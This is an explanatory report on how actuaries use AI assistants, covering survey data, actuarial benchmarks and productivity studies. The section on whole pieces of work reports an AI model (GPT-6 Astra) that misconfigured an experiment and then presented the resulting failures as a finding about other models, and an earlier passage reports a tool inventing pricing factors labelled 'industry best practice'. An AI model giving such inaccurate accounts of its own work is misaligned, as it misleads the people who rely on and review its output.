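# AI co-pilots in actuarial work: reliability, human review and the risk of deskilling

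## What do actuaries use AI assistants for?

An actuary estimates what uncertain future events will cost, and when. Insurers and pension funds need these estimates because they promise payments long before they know how much those will cost. A motor insurer collects a premium in January for crashes that have not happened yet, and a pension fund takes contributions from a thirty-year-old towards an income that may run until 2090. Many actuaries now do part of this work with an AI co-pilot, or assistant, though they remain answerable for the result. The assistant uses a language model, an AI system that produces text and code in response to a request. Depending on the tool, it completes code, answers in a chat or carries out steps itself.

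Most actuarial work falls into four areas. In pricing, actuaries find the premium that will cover expected claims, expenses and a margin. In reserving, they estimate the reserve, which is the money an insurer sets aside for claims it still expects to pay on policies it has already sold. In capital work, they estimate the further sum the insurer should hold in case things go far worse than expected, for instance in the worst year out of two hundred. In pensions, they compare a fund's assets with today's value of all the pensions it has promised, then advise on how much the employer should pay in.

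To produce any of these figures, the actuary builds an actuarial model, a calculation that usually involves no AI. It may be a spreadsheet, a program in a language such as Python, or a file in specialist software. The model uses data (policies, claims, members' ages) and assumptions (how many people die at each age, how many cancel their policies, what investments earn) to calculate a premium, a reserve or a capital figure. Some models are very large. Nii Amoo Decardi Nelson, an actuarial intern, describes a workbook with more than 60 tabs for pricing group life insurance. The essay appears in *2025 AI* (2025), a collection from the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, the research arm of a US-based professional body. Many life insurers also still depend on old programs in APL, a terse language from the 1960s. Prabhdeep Singh argues in the Institute's March 2026 bulletin that AI has made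 it realistic to translate them into Python.

An actuary starts by reconciling the data to the company's accounts and removing bad records, then chooses a method and assumptions and does the calculation. The actuary compares the result with last year's and with a rougher estimate made another way, and a colleague reviews all of the work. Someone then writes a report and, where a law or a client requires a formal opinion, signs it. Actuaries can use an AI assistant at any of these stages, including the checks.

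Much reserving for property and liability insurance uses a table called a claims triangle. Each row is an accident year, the year in which the crashes, fires or injuries happened. Each column is an age, measured in years from the start of the accident year. Each cell holds the total that the insurer had paid, by that age, on that year's accidents. The row for 2018 is long because those claims have had years to arrive and settle, while the row for 2025 holds a single figure. The known cells therefore form a triangle at the upper left, and the lower right is empty because those payments lie in the future. The actuary estimates the missing cells, usually by assuming that the totals for recent years will grow with age much as those for older years did, and must sign off on the estimate before the actual figures are known.

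### Completion, chat and agents

The narrowest kind of help is in-line code completion. The actuary designs the code and types it in an editor, while the tool suggests the next few words or lines, which the actuary can accept or ignore. For example, an actuary writing a function to look up each policyholder's death rate by age and sex might type its name and first line, and the tool might then suggest the rest.

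In a chat, the actuary describes a task, attaches material, and gets back a block of code, a formula, a summary or a draft. Decardi Nelson tried this on the group life workbook, with mixed results. After a couple of weeks learning how the workbook worked, the intern gave detailed notes to the employer's AI tool and asked it to build a complete, simpler version. The output did not follow some of the instructions and included pricing factors with no source, which the tool labelled "industry best practice". After hours of corrections, Decardi Nelson decided that building it from scratch would be faster, and did so. Later the same tool, working from the intern's own plan and some starting Python code, produced a useful application that draws the workbook's formulas as a network and traces any cell back to its inputs.

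That is one intern's experience with one 2025 tool, and current assistants may well do better on the first task. The way Decardi Nelson noticed the invented factors is more likely to remain relevant. The intern had already marked some of them for a reasonability check during weeks of slow reading before using any AI.

An agent is an assistant that carries out a chain of steps, such as writing code, running it and correcting it, without a prompt for each step. The best-known actuarial example is an experience study by the actuary Mark Spong. An experience study compares what happened to an insurer's customers with what its assumptions predicted (so many deaths against so many expected) so that the actuary can correct the assumptions. Spong connected an AI system directly to a Python environment and used a mortality dataset. According to the summary in the July bulletin of the Society of Actuaries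 Research Institute (2026), the agent could do the following:

- explore the data, then write and run its own code
- test hypotheses, and build and evaluate statistical models
- work out which factors drove the results
- draft the actuarial report

The actuary's role was to ask business questions in ordinary language, steer the investigation and judge the results. Spong presented this as a proof of concept, so it shows that the chain can run from start to finish, but not how often it would do so correctly. The hurdles in the summary are mostly organisational: control over data, cost, redesigned workflows, and auditability, meaning whether someone else can reconstruct how the study reached its figures.

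In practice, these forms differ in how much work a person receives at once. Completion supplies a few lines at a time, while an agent delivers a finished study. Some actuaries deliberately keep the portions small. Dave Ingram, a retired risk management actuary on the Society of Actuaries' board, describes from personal experience breaking a coding project into small elements, having the AI code each one separately, and joining them at the end, so that the design remains the actuary's (Ingram, in *AI Meets AW (Actuarial Wisdom)*). Ingram worries that otherwise people will come to rely on the co-pilot until it is doing the work alone.

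### Who uses them, and how much

On 1 December 2026, the Society of Actuaries (2026) announced the newest research on the profession, the first report of its Foresight Project with the research group MIT FutureTech. *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) describes the research as exploratory. It reports the finding that insurers designed their governance for deterministic models, where the same input always gives the same output, and that this governance is straining under generative AI.

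The most detailed counts of who uses AI for what come from *SOA Member AI Survey* (Alaimo, 2025), which reports answers from 518 members of the Society of Actuaries in the summer of 2025. The figures below are a baseline from before much of the recent progress in agents. The Society's research arm was collecting answers for a 2026 update in March.

Most respondents spent some time on AI each week, but usually less than five hours. Among actuaries with more than ten years' experience, 63% spent under five hours a week and 18% spent none. Among those with ten years or less, 57% spent under five hours and 27% spent none. Only about 5% of either group spent more than ten hours. These figures overstate use a little, because the question covered time spent "learning about and/or using" AI or machine learning. It would count someone who read articles about chatbots for an hour a week, or who fitted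 a conventional statistical model with machine-learning software. Ingram's statement that about 80% of respondents used AI is therefore best read as an upper limit.

The members who did spend time on AI could name several uses:

| Use | Ten years' experience or less | More than ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Learning or brainstorming ideas | 50% | 60% |
| Writing or interpreting documents | 48% | 54% |
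| Chatbots | 50% | 40% |
| Code generation | 48% | 29% |
| Traditional language-processing tasks | 33% | 38% |

Senior actuaries who used AI in 2025 typically used it for reading, writing and thinking aloud, and most did not use it to write code. Younger actuaries were more likely to avoid AI, but those who did use it were much more likely to have it generate code. However, fewer than 90 respondents had ten years' experience or less, so the 48% represents at most about thirty people. Chance alone could explain the gap in non-use. The gap in coding is less likely to be due to chance, and it matters more here because the people with the least practice at checking the results are the most likely to use AI for its most technical task.

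AI agents were still mostly a future possibility. Alaimo found that 53% of the senior group and 40% of the junior group thought they would probably bring agents into their work.

Users of AI assistants in 2025 named time savings far more often than any other benefit, with 80% of senior and 87% of junior users choosing it. Improved accuracy came last among the listed benefits, at 19% and 14%. These figures reflect users' impressions, since nobody timed the work or counted the mistakes.

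The survey gives a fair picture of senior life, health and pensions actuaries in North America, but it is a poor guide to actuaries who work with claims triangles every day. About 83% of respondents had more than ten years' experience, 85% practised in North America, and some had retired. The main gap is in general or property and casualty insurance, where only about 4% of respondents worked. In the United States, actuaries in that field largely belong to a different body, the Casualty Actuarial Society. Members also chose whether to answer, and the topic draws strong feelings. When Alaimo asked which applications people wanted their organisation to adopt, 31% of the replies were "none" or outright opposition.

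In a 2026 survey by the Society of Pension Professionals, a UK industry body, every respondent used AI, up from 87% a year earlier (Actuarial Post, *AI usage is now universal across the pensions industry*, 2026). Speed was again the top benefit, chosen by 53%, and the same share named invented or inaccurate output as the biggest risk.

The description of AI use as "universal" needs some qualification. Actuarial Post's *Survey confirms widespread pensions industry take up of AI* reports that the 2025 round covered administrators, lawyers, consultants and trustees as well as actuaries, and that the 87% were people who said their firm used AI. A firm can use AI while most of its actuaries do not. In that round, 77% of respondents used AI in only 1% to 5% of their services. The Society's headline results for 2026 give no comparable figure for current use, only that 69% expected AI to reach "up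 to 50%" of their services, which could include very light use. They also omit the number of respondents. The sample may have been small, since shares such as 53%, 21%, 16% and 11% are what 10, 4, 3 and 2 people out of 19 would give.

For *Actuaries face an AI reckoning*, Davis interviewed Philip Natoli, whose team uses AI heavily. Natoli is chief actuary of ERGO NEXT, a California insurer of small businesses and part of the Munich Re group. He said that many of his staff now use Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini as their main way into the day's work, and open one before anything else. He had also recently asked an agent to build a reserve study from a dataset. It took seconds, which he said was "really a shock". Early in his career, at the accounting and consulting firm EY, building and rebuilding such models in Excel had been a full-time job.

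Natoli is a manager who wants his team to adopt these tools, and says he has tried to break down some of the profession's natural caution. He did not say how many of the fast studies contained errors or how long his staff took to check them. His account shows how far one willing team had gone by 2026, but it is not evidence of what the average insurer does. He acknowledged that analyses now arrive in far greater volume and that "the actuary still has to stand in front of all of them".

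Whether an AI assistant is worth using depends partly on how much time it saves once someone has found and corrected its errors. Users in 2025 were confident that assistants saved time but doubted their accuracy, and checking a reserve study that an assistant built in seconds may take days.

The May bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026) advises firms to treat AI as a tool and never as the author of record, and to require human involvement in pricing, reserve and capital results. Human review protects policyholders only to the extent that reviewers can find the mistakes.

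Reviewers may also lose their own skill. Natoli said he would be nervous if he were a graduate entering the field now, because the junior work that used to train people is shrinking. In the July bulletin, Dave Dillon, chair of the Society of Actuaries, warned of a workforce that is good at prompting but cannot defend its assumptions under pressure.

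## How well does AI do actuarial tasks without help?

How many errors a reviewer has to find depends on how often the AI assistant makes mistakes. Researchers usually measure this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers given to several language models under the same conditions. Two actuarial benchmarks appeared in 2026, and the best language models did very well on the exam questions in both. Scores were lower on the tasks in the larger benchmark that are closer to an actuary's actual work.

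In *INS-ActBench*, Chen, Lin and Xu (2026) started with more than 100,000 exam and sample questions released by 16 actuarial associations. They removed old questions, near-duplicates and any that needed a picture, which left 12,050. About four-fifths of these (9,749) are multiple-choice questions that test knowledge and have one right answer. In a typical question, the task is to work out today's value of a lifetime income for a 45-year-old with a raised risk of death in the coming year.

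Another 1,149 questions are based on company case studies. The language model receives a file with the company's history, accounts and operating figures, and has to pick every true statement from a list. The files average 58,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), about the length of a short novel.

The remaining 1,152 are practical tasks, 636 on spreadsheets and 516 in R, a programming language for statistics. One spreadsheet task is to calculate the annual inflation rate for every month from January 2004 to December 2019 from a given price index. The language model writes code to produce the answers, and the researchers run it and check the results.

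The marking is strict. In a case, an answer with one missing or extra statement gets no marks. In a practical task, each number has to be within 0.2% of the reference answer. For a reserve of £10 million, that means within £20,000.

Chen and colleagues gave the benchmark to nine language models, and a sample of it to five people trained in actuarial science. The table shows five of the nine models, with scores in percent.

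| | Knowledge | Cases | Spreadsheets | R code | All practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 | 56.3 | 67.7 | 71.1 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5 | 55.5 | 67.0 | 69.0 | 67.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.1 | 43.3 | 60.6 | 71.3 | 65.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.9 | 24.8 | 29.5 | 69.0 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.1 | 20.2 | 16.3 | 64.0 | 37.7 |
| Five people | 84.4 | 79.6 | 79.1 | 90.7 | 84.9 |

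GPT-5.5 scored nine points higher than the people tested on knowledge, but 23 points lower on cases and 16 points lower on practical tasks. The people's scores were much more even. The weakest person scored 72% on cases and 77% on practical tasks, higher than any of the language models.

The spreadsheet results matter because so much actuarial work happens in Excel. In R, even the small Qwen scored within about seven points of GPT-5.5, but on spreadsheets it scored only 16%, and Kimi fell from 69% to under 30%. This is probably because a model has to find its way around a workbook before it can calculate anything. Exam workbooks are also small compared with some used in practice. The group life workbook that an intern's AI tool could not handle in 2025 had more than 60 tabs.

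Chen and colleagues sorted the wrong answers in the practical part into three classes:

- Tool call failure: the language model never turns the task into code that runs, so there is no output.
- Function usage error: the code starts, but it reads the wrong data, refers to the wrong cells or misuses a function.
- Modelling and calculation error: the code runs and a number comes out, but the actuarial method, the formula or the derivation is wrong.

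Tool call failures accounted for only a small share of the lost marks. Most came from errors in handling functions and data or in the actuarial reasoning itself. These errors are harder for a reviewer to catch, because a wrong number is easier to overlook than code that fails to start.

Scores also varied with the origin of the question. Chen and colleagues compared North American exams, UK exams and those of 13 smaller associations, from China and Japan to Brazil and Israel. On practical tasks, GPT-5.5 scored about 80% on both the North American and the UK material but 61% on the rest. Chen and colleagues attribute such differences to local insurance regulation.

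The case scores don't fit well with the idea that unfamiliar local rules are the main problem, since the smaller associations' case questions should then have been among the hardest. GPT-5.5 did best on those questions (74%, against 55% for North American and 43% for UK ones), as did seven of the other eight language models. Differences in how associations write their exams might explain the pattern just as well. Whatever the cause, a score on North American exams may not apply to UK work.

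### How far to trust the gap

The human scores come from one person with a doctorate in actuarial science, three with master's degrees and one undergraduate. Chen and colleagues call them experts, but do not say that any was a qualified, practising actuary. Each person answered 300 questions, 100 from each part, over about 20 hours. They could use Excel, R and electronic textbooks, but not the internet. The language models answered all 12,050 questions.

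With only 100 questions, the choice of questions alone could shift an average near 80% by about eight points either way. That is too little to explain the gaps on cases and practical tasks. The language models' lead on knowledge is only just outside that range, and the best of the five people scored 92%.

The conditions also favoured the people on practical tasks. They worked in Excel, where a bad formula often shows up at once as a strange number. The language models received each workbook converted to text and had one attempt at writing the code. The models could not run the code, look at the result or ask anyone what a column meant. An agent can at least run its code and look at the result, so the 69% probably understates what an actuary would get from a current tool.

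All-or-nothing marking lowers the case scores too. One published example lists eight statements about an airline's finances. Someone who judges each statement correctly 93% of the time, independently of the others, would get all eight right 56% of the time, which is GPT-5.5's score. Matching the human score of 80% would require about 97% accuracy on each statement. So the large gap on cases may come from a fairly small difference in accuracy on individual statements.

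Chen and colleagues re-marked the language models' cases, giving half credit for incomplete answers. Gemini's score rose from 55.5% to 69.5% and GPT-5.5's from 56.3% to 64.3%, but both were still below the human score under the strict rule. They conclude that language models more often overlook a true statement than choose a false one.

That is plausible for Gemini but doubtful for GPT-5.5. If half credit went only to answers that were incomplete but contained nothing false, GPT-5.5's eight-point gain means that 16% of its answers were merely incomplete and about 28% were wrong in some other way, presumably because they included a false statement. The proportions are roughly reversed for Gemini.

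The high knowledge scores do not seem to come from memorised exam answers. GPT-5.5 scored 94.5% on questions from the May 2026 exams, which are unlikely to have been in its training data, and 93.2% on older ones. The quality of the answer key is harder to judge. The checkers revised nearly 10% of the questions, but they spent only about a minute on each knowledge or case question and three minutes on each practical one. Some reference answers are probably still wrong, which would lower all scores.

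The biggest problem with these figures is their age. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single index of general capability. On this index, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Chen and colleagues tested none of these three models. Newer language models would probably do better on INS-ActBench, but the index cannot show by how much.

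The closest newer scores for long office tasks are from other professions. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour assignments in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, which agents carry out with Google's office software. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored highest, at 75.5%, plus or minus about five points. Mercor reported these results on its own test, and investment banking spreadsheets differ from reserving models. Still, the results suggest that such work is not yet routine, even for better language models with real tools.

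### Choosing an answer and working one out

Multiple-choice tests can overstate a language model's ability, because ruling out wrong options is often easier than finding the right answer without any options. *ActuBench* (Schmidt, 2026) tested 50 language models with and without answer options. Anthropic's Claude wrote the questions from Wikipedia notes on topics in the international actuarial syllabus, and OpenAI's o3 checked them.

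Four language models tied at 98% on 100 multiple-choice questions, which Schmidt picked as the hardest half of a larger pool. On 100 open questions the best score was 87%, and several of the leading models scored 10 to 15 points lower than they had on multiple choice. Another language model marked each final answer by comparing it with the known one.

Schmidt attributes the drop to the missing answer options. That may be only part of the reason, because the open questions differed from the multiple-choice ones and were all calculations, the type that had best separated strong from weak language models in early trials. Faulty questions could also have contributed. The checker objected to about three in five of the drafts for the multiple-choice pool. About one in six still had an unresolved objection after one attempt at repair, and Schmidt flagged those but kept them.

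No people took ActuBench, so it cannot show whether an actuary would score higher or lower than 87%. Wikipedia also covers little of the national regulation that actuaries work under. The scores are best read as a measure of textbook knowledge, and they agree with the results from the knowledge part of INS-ActBench.

Google's Gemma 4, which anyone can download, scored 85% on the multiple-choice questions while running on consumer hardware. This result may interest insurers that do not want to send policyholder data to an outside company.

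### Narrow tasks with a checkable answer

Results look very different when the task is small and someone has specified it precisely. Hatzesberger and Nonneman (2025), in *Advanced Applications of Generative AI in Actuarial Science*, a paper they have since updated with 2026 language models, extracted figures from the 2025 annual reports of the insurers AXA, Generali and Zurich. They wanted the following from each:

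- the capital ratio, which compares the insurer's capital with what its regulator requires
- the discount rates that convert future payments into today's money
- the ratings that agencies such as Moody's give to the insurer's financial strength

A program cut each report into short passages and found up to ten that best matched the request. A language model then used those passages to fill in a fixed form. The test covered five language models, three insurers and three kinds of information, and repeated each combination 20 times, for a total of 900 extractions. An extraction passed only if everything in it matched what Hatzesberger and Nonneman had taken from the report by hand. For Generali's discount rates, all 18 numbers had to be correct.

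All five language models extracted the capital ratios and discount rates correctly every time. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had perfect scores on the ratings, but GPT-5.4 mini passed only 71.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 mini 66.7%. The search had found the right passages, so the models failed by misreading them. AXA's report gives separate ratings for the holding company and for its main insurance subsidiaries, and the smaller models confused the two. Sometimes a model also returned a rating of the company's debt instead of a rating of its strength as an insurer.

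GPT-4.1 mini scored 66.7%, which is what it would have scored if it failed on one insurer in all 20 runs and always passed on the other two. If that is what happened, an actuary who repeated the request as a check would have received the same wrong answer again.

Hatzesberger and Nonneman's article on the test, in the May bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute, has different figures for two of the language models. GPT-5.4 mini passed 91.7% of the ratings extractions, 20 points higher than the other figure, and Sonnet 4.6 passed 98.3%. Either the answers or the marking changed between rounds. A firm that chose the cheaper model because of the higher figure might get less accurate results than it expected.

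The 900 extractions were nine lookups repeated many times, with instructions written for the purpose and documents that contained the answer. They show that a good language model can do this job reliably once someone has set it up well. They provide little evidence of how it would perform on a report from an insurer outside the test, which may use another layout or leave the figure out.

Hatzesberger and Nonneman also had their team of AI agents do a task closer to actuarial modelling, translating two reserving programs from R into Python. One program used the chain ladder, the standard method of completing a claims triangle. The other fitted a statistical model and simulated a range of possible reserves. The researchers had written 14 or 15 tests for each translation beforehand, and both translated programs passed all of them in all ten runs.

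The agents did not always succeed at the first attempt, and one run of the harder program needed four rounds of correction. But they could run the code, see which tests it had failed and try again, none of which INS-ActBench allowed. They also had an original program whose results defined what was correct. An actuary who builds a new reserving model has no such original. Even with one, Hatzesberger and Nonneman warn, a translation could pass every test and still contain errors in code that the tests don't run.

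### Whole pieces of work

An actuarial assignment usually combines many narrow tasks with decisions about which to do and what the results mean. The most recent evidence on work of that kind comes from Epoch AI, which gives language models tasks its own staff do and marks the output by the standard it expects of employees. The tasks involve gathering context, analysing data and writing up findings, which are also large parts of an experience study, but none of them is actuarial.

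*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that six language models attempted 11 tasks in the October 2026 round. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the marking criteria on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). That paper counts 65% as a fail, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. The criteria the models met may also have been the easier ones. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement.

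One of the errors would worry anyone who signs off on an experience study. While running a pilot experiment on other language models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, although its own settings had caused them.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported the next round in November. Again, none of the six language models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index.

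Later in November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including finance, but judged it bad at software engineering. An insurer choosing between assistants would learn more from testing them on a few of its own old assignments, where it already knows the right answers, than from an overall ranking.

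Epoch's averages may also slightly understate AI's ability, because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. It dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 began to produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt most of the time, and its staff now partly automate that step. Hong and colleagues write that AI's output on the remaining tasks can be helpful, but that a person still has to evaluate it and fix each mistake.

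## Do AI assistants make analysts and actuaries faster?

An AI assistant can write actuarial code in seconds, but the actuary still has to explain the task, check the result and fix the mistakes. Igor Nikitin and Jose Sanchez included this work in the timings for a small experiment, which they describe in the March 2026 bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute. Sanchez, an actuary and experienced software engineer, made the same change to a pension modelling platform twice. It took him six hours working in his usual way and eight hours with AI as the main author.

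The change added a benefit for the surviving spouse of a pension plan member who dies before retiring, paid as a regular income from a set age. The calculation is hard because members can retire at several ages. If a member could have retired at 60 or 62 and dies at 63, the plan owes this benefit only if the member had not yet retired. The calculation therefore has to track, at each age, how likely a member is to be alive and not yet retired.

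Sanchez had to edit five files. Four needed only small changes to register the new benefit type, and the fifth needed a new version of an existing annuity calculation, with different logic. The finished code had to run and pass a defined set of test cases, and code that was almost right counted as a failure.

On the first day, Sanchez read the design documents, planned the edits, wrote them and ran the tests. He used the coding assistant GitHub Copilot for in-line completion, so the six hours already include some help from AI. The next day he used Copilot's chat and similar tools to generate as much of the code as possible. He began with a brief request and left the AI to make the changes, but after about an hour this clearly wasn't working. He then wrote detailed prompts about the platform and the benefit. The AI got the four small edits mostly right and produced a reasonable outline for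 the fifth file, but the actuarial logic was wrong. After two more rounds the code was nearly right, and Sanchez fixed the rest by hand.

Nikitin and Sanchez attribute the extra time to writing long prompts and to repeated, tiring review of calculations that were almost right. They found in-line completion, which delivers a few lines at a time, helpful throughout. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using AI, and in-line completion was faster.

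The comparison covers only one person doing one task, and a two-hour difference could come from a bad day. The order probably helped the AI, because Sanchez had already solved the problem once when he started writing prompts. But he may have had much more practice at his usual method than at directing an AI. He and Nikitin also founded the company that sells the platform, which gives them a commercial interest in the value of experienced modellers.

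The eight-hour figure is also out of date. AI companies have released much stronger language models since March, and an agent can now test and correct its own code, as Hatzesberger and Nonneman's agents did with reserving programs. Repeating the experiment today might well produce a different winner.

### Where the time goes

The average time for a task with AI as the main author follows from a simple identity:

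AI time = briefing + review + (chance of rework × rework time)

Briefing is the time the actuary spends explaining the task. Review is the time spent checking the draft, and rework is the time spent fixing any problems found.

In an invented example, a task takes six hours by hand. With AI, briefing takes one hour, review takes two, and rework takes four when the draft needs it. If half of the drafts need rework, the average is 1 + 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 5 hours, which saves an hour. If 80% need it, the average is 6.2 hours, which is 0.2 hours longer than by hand. The two methods take the same time on average when 75% of drafts need rework.

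The five hours in this example is an average. A task takes three hours if the draft is good and seven if it is bad, so at a 50% chance of rework, half of all tasks take longer than they would by hand. An actuary who tries AI on two or three tasks could easily overestimate or underestimate how much time it saves on average.

Better language models make rework less likely, but even without rework the task takes three hours, because someone has to brief the AI and check its work. Eliminating rework would therefore only double the actuary's speed on this task, unless the AI also shortened briefing or review. For a tenfold gain, the whole task would have to take 36 minutes.

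The identity understates the time needed with AI because it omits rechecking a corrected draft, which is usually necessary. If rechecking takes another two hours, the average at a 50% chance of rework rises to six hours and the saving disappears. A colleague reviews manual work too, so the six-hour figure for manual work should include that review and any resulting corrections.

A time log also doesn't show whether a review was thorough. An actuary who cuts a review from two hours to thirty minutes will look faster but will probably find fewer errors, which lowers the measured rework rate and makes the AI look more accurate than it is.

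Shane Leib, an actuary who teaches at the University of Notre Dame, argues more broadly in the May bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute that time saved on drafting tends to return later as two kinds of "debt". Verification debt is the extra effort of proving that AI-assisted output is correct, and defensibility debt is the extra effort of explaining why, for example to a regulator. Someone who receives a finished calculation has to reconstruct an explanation that they would mostly have worked out by building it line by line.

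Leib expects these drawbacks to be greater in actuarial modelling than in programming. Much of what an actuary needs to know about product features, tax rules and past decisions is only partly written down, so it is hard to put in a prompt. A wrong reserve can also look reasonable, so the mistake may surface only months later in an audit, after it has spread into other figures and decisions. By then it takes much longer to repair.

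This account is plausible and fits Sanchez's second day well, but Leib did not time any actuarial work. The article's evidence is a 2025 trial with programmers by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Leib does not discuss the newer, more favourable results that METR published three months before the article appeared. Leib accepts that AI may come to speed up some expert work, and would let actuaries use it freely for low-risk tasks such as formatting change logs.

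Some of the extra work may also be temporary. In the same bulletin, Dave Dillon lists training, early rework and heavier review among the hidden costs of introducing AI, and expects the review burden to be highest at first. A firm that measures only its first month with a new assistant could underestimate how much it will eventually save.

### Actuaries who report large gains

Other actuaries describe much larger gains than those in the invented example. In *Insights from AI Use in Actuarial Practice*, Singh (2025) writes that building a simple life insurance valuation system in an unfamiliar programming language might take several months without AI and days with it. Singh puts the improvement at close to tenfold in many cases.

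The essay draws on two months of part-time experiments by Singh alone, none of them client work. Singh did not also build the system without AI, so the "several months" is an estimate of how long that would have taken. Both results can be right, because Singh would have spent much of that time learning the language. Sanchez already knew his platform and its language, so AI could not save him that time.

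The time an assistant saves also depends on the kind of calculation. Singh was programming textbook functions that build on one another. Once the code can value a policy that pays out whenever the customer dies, an actuary can ask in one plain English sentence for the version that pays only if death comes within twenty years, then check the answer against published values. But Singh warns that an uncorrected mistake carries over into every function that uses the faulty one, which would make late corrections time-consuming.

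The Canadian Institute of Actuaries' *AI in Actuarial Science*, an article by three staff of EY in Canada, describes two tools that cut the time needed to deliver analysis "from days to minutes". One answers questions about actuarial results in ordinary language. The other takes a spreadsheet that an actuary has built for one product, turns it into reusable code, and extends the calculation to the insurer's other products.

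The article contains no timings. One of its authors also sponsors the development of such tools at EY, so the claim comes from people with a stake in it. The article makes the claim conditional on the insurer having well-organised data and on actuaries defining the logic and validating the output. The "minutes" exclude the time needed to build the database and the first spreadsheet. That may add little time per question if people ask hundreds of questions a year, but it could be most of the work for a one-off analysis.

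One of the article's examples also shows that a quick answer may be incomplete. Someone asks why reserves rose from $100 million to $110 million in a quarter. With the relevant data in the prompt, the AI attributes $4 million to a lower discount rate and $4 million to new mortality assumptions. Both figures are sound. It then assigns the remaining $2 million to "other factors" and lists common causes, such as model updates. An actuary who has to defend the reserve would still need to find out what caused that fifth of the increase.

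AI assistants seem to save time more reliably when the task is looking things up in documents. Arun Paul, an actuary at the reinsurer SCOR, reviews treaties, the contracts under which one insurer passes risk to another. In the March bulletin, Paul describes spending half an hour turning pages to find items such as termination rights. Copilot found them at once and gave the page numbers. Paul later built an agent that extracts the same terms from many treaties, and work that used to take hours now takes "a fraction of the time".

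Paul gives no exact times either, but the work could still be faster after time spent checking, because the page numbers let Paul open the right page and compare. They are less help when the AI misses a clause, because it gives no page number for that clause.

### Accountants and financial analysts

Neighbouring professions have larger studies. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) combined a survey of 277 accountants with records of hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms. The firms used AI-based accounting software whose features include categorising transactions, summarising contracts and flagging unusual entries. The survey took place in November 2024 and March 2025, and almost all respondents used the same company's software.

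The main results are these:

- Accountants who used AI supported 55% more clients a week than those who did not.
- Extensive users spent 8.5 percentage points less of their time on data entry, or about 3.5 hours in a 40-hour week. They spent more time on talking to clients and checking quality.
- Accountants who used AI closed the monthly books 7.5 days sooner.
- Their ledgers used 12% more separate accounts, for example by splitting payroll into bonuses and benefits.

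None of these four results shows that AI caused the difference. Choi and Xie point out in the trial's registration that the firms in the study chose to use AI. Firms that adopt new software early may already have been better organised or had simpler clients. Choi and Xie therefore added a pilot experiment that randomly assigned accountants to work with or without AI. According to a passage quoted in *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), the group with AI categorised transactions faster and more accurately. Random assignment makes this result causal, but categorising transactions is a much narrower task than running an accounting practice.

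The 55% is particularly hard to interpret because saving 3.5 hours a week on data entry seems too little to let users handle 55% more clients. The AI may have sped up other tasks. The users may also have done less for each client or worked longer; CFO Dive quotes Choi and Xie as finding that they logged more billable hours. The number of heavy users was probably small, since MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive* reports that only about 10% of the 277 used AI in their daily routine.

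The 7.5 days are calendar days, so they do not measure hours worked. On average, accountants took about three weeks after the end of a month to close its books, and AI users took about two. Similarly, a ledger with more accounts is more detailed but not necessarily more accurate, because a restaurant bill recorded in the wrong specific account adds as much detail as one recorded in the right account.

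The most useful finding for actuaries may be which tasks accountants used AI for. More experienced accountants used AI more than others to sort transactions but less for accruals, which are estimates of income or costs that belong to a period even though the cash has not yet been received or paid. Reserves are the same general kind of estimate. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, adds that accountants used the tools mainly for bookkeeping and hardly at all for audit or valuation. A bookkeeper can check a category at a glance, so reviewing each item takes almost no time. The study gives good reason to expect AI to save time when an actuary cleans claims data, but much less reason to expect this when the actuary sets a reserve.

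Stock analysts' work is closer to reserving, because they estimate figures that nobody knows yet. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) examines how their reports changed after the data company FactSet added AI to its platform, using reports written without FactSet as a comparison. With the AI platform, reports became richer in content and came out sooner after companies announced earnings, but the analysts' forecasts became less accurate relative to those of other analysts. Unusual trading after a report was also 21% lower, which suggests that investors learned less from it.

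Self-selection is less of a problem in this comparison than in the one between accountants, because FactSet decided when to introduce the AI. Analysts who relied on FactSet may still have differed from the rest in other ways. The drop in accuracy could have come from the AI's errors, or from analysts having more material than they could digest. In either case, a firm that tracked only how quickly its analysts published would have counted the change as a success. In a trial with management consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues likewise found that AI helped with some tasks but worsened the results of another.

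### Programmers, and why felt speed misleads

Leib's argument draws on the best-known trial of experts working with AI. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

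Before they started, the programmers expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it.

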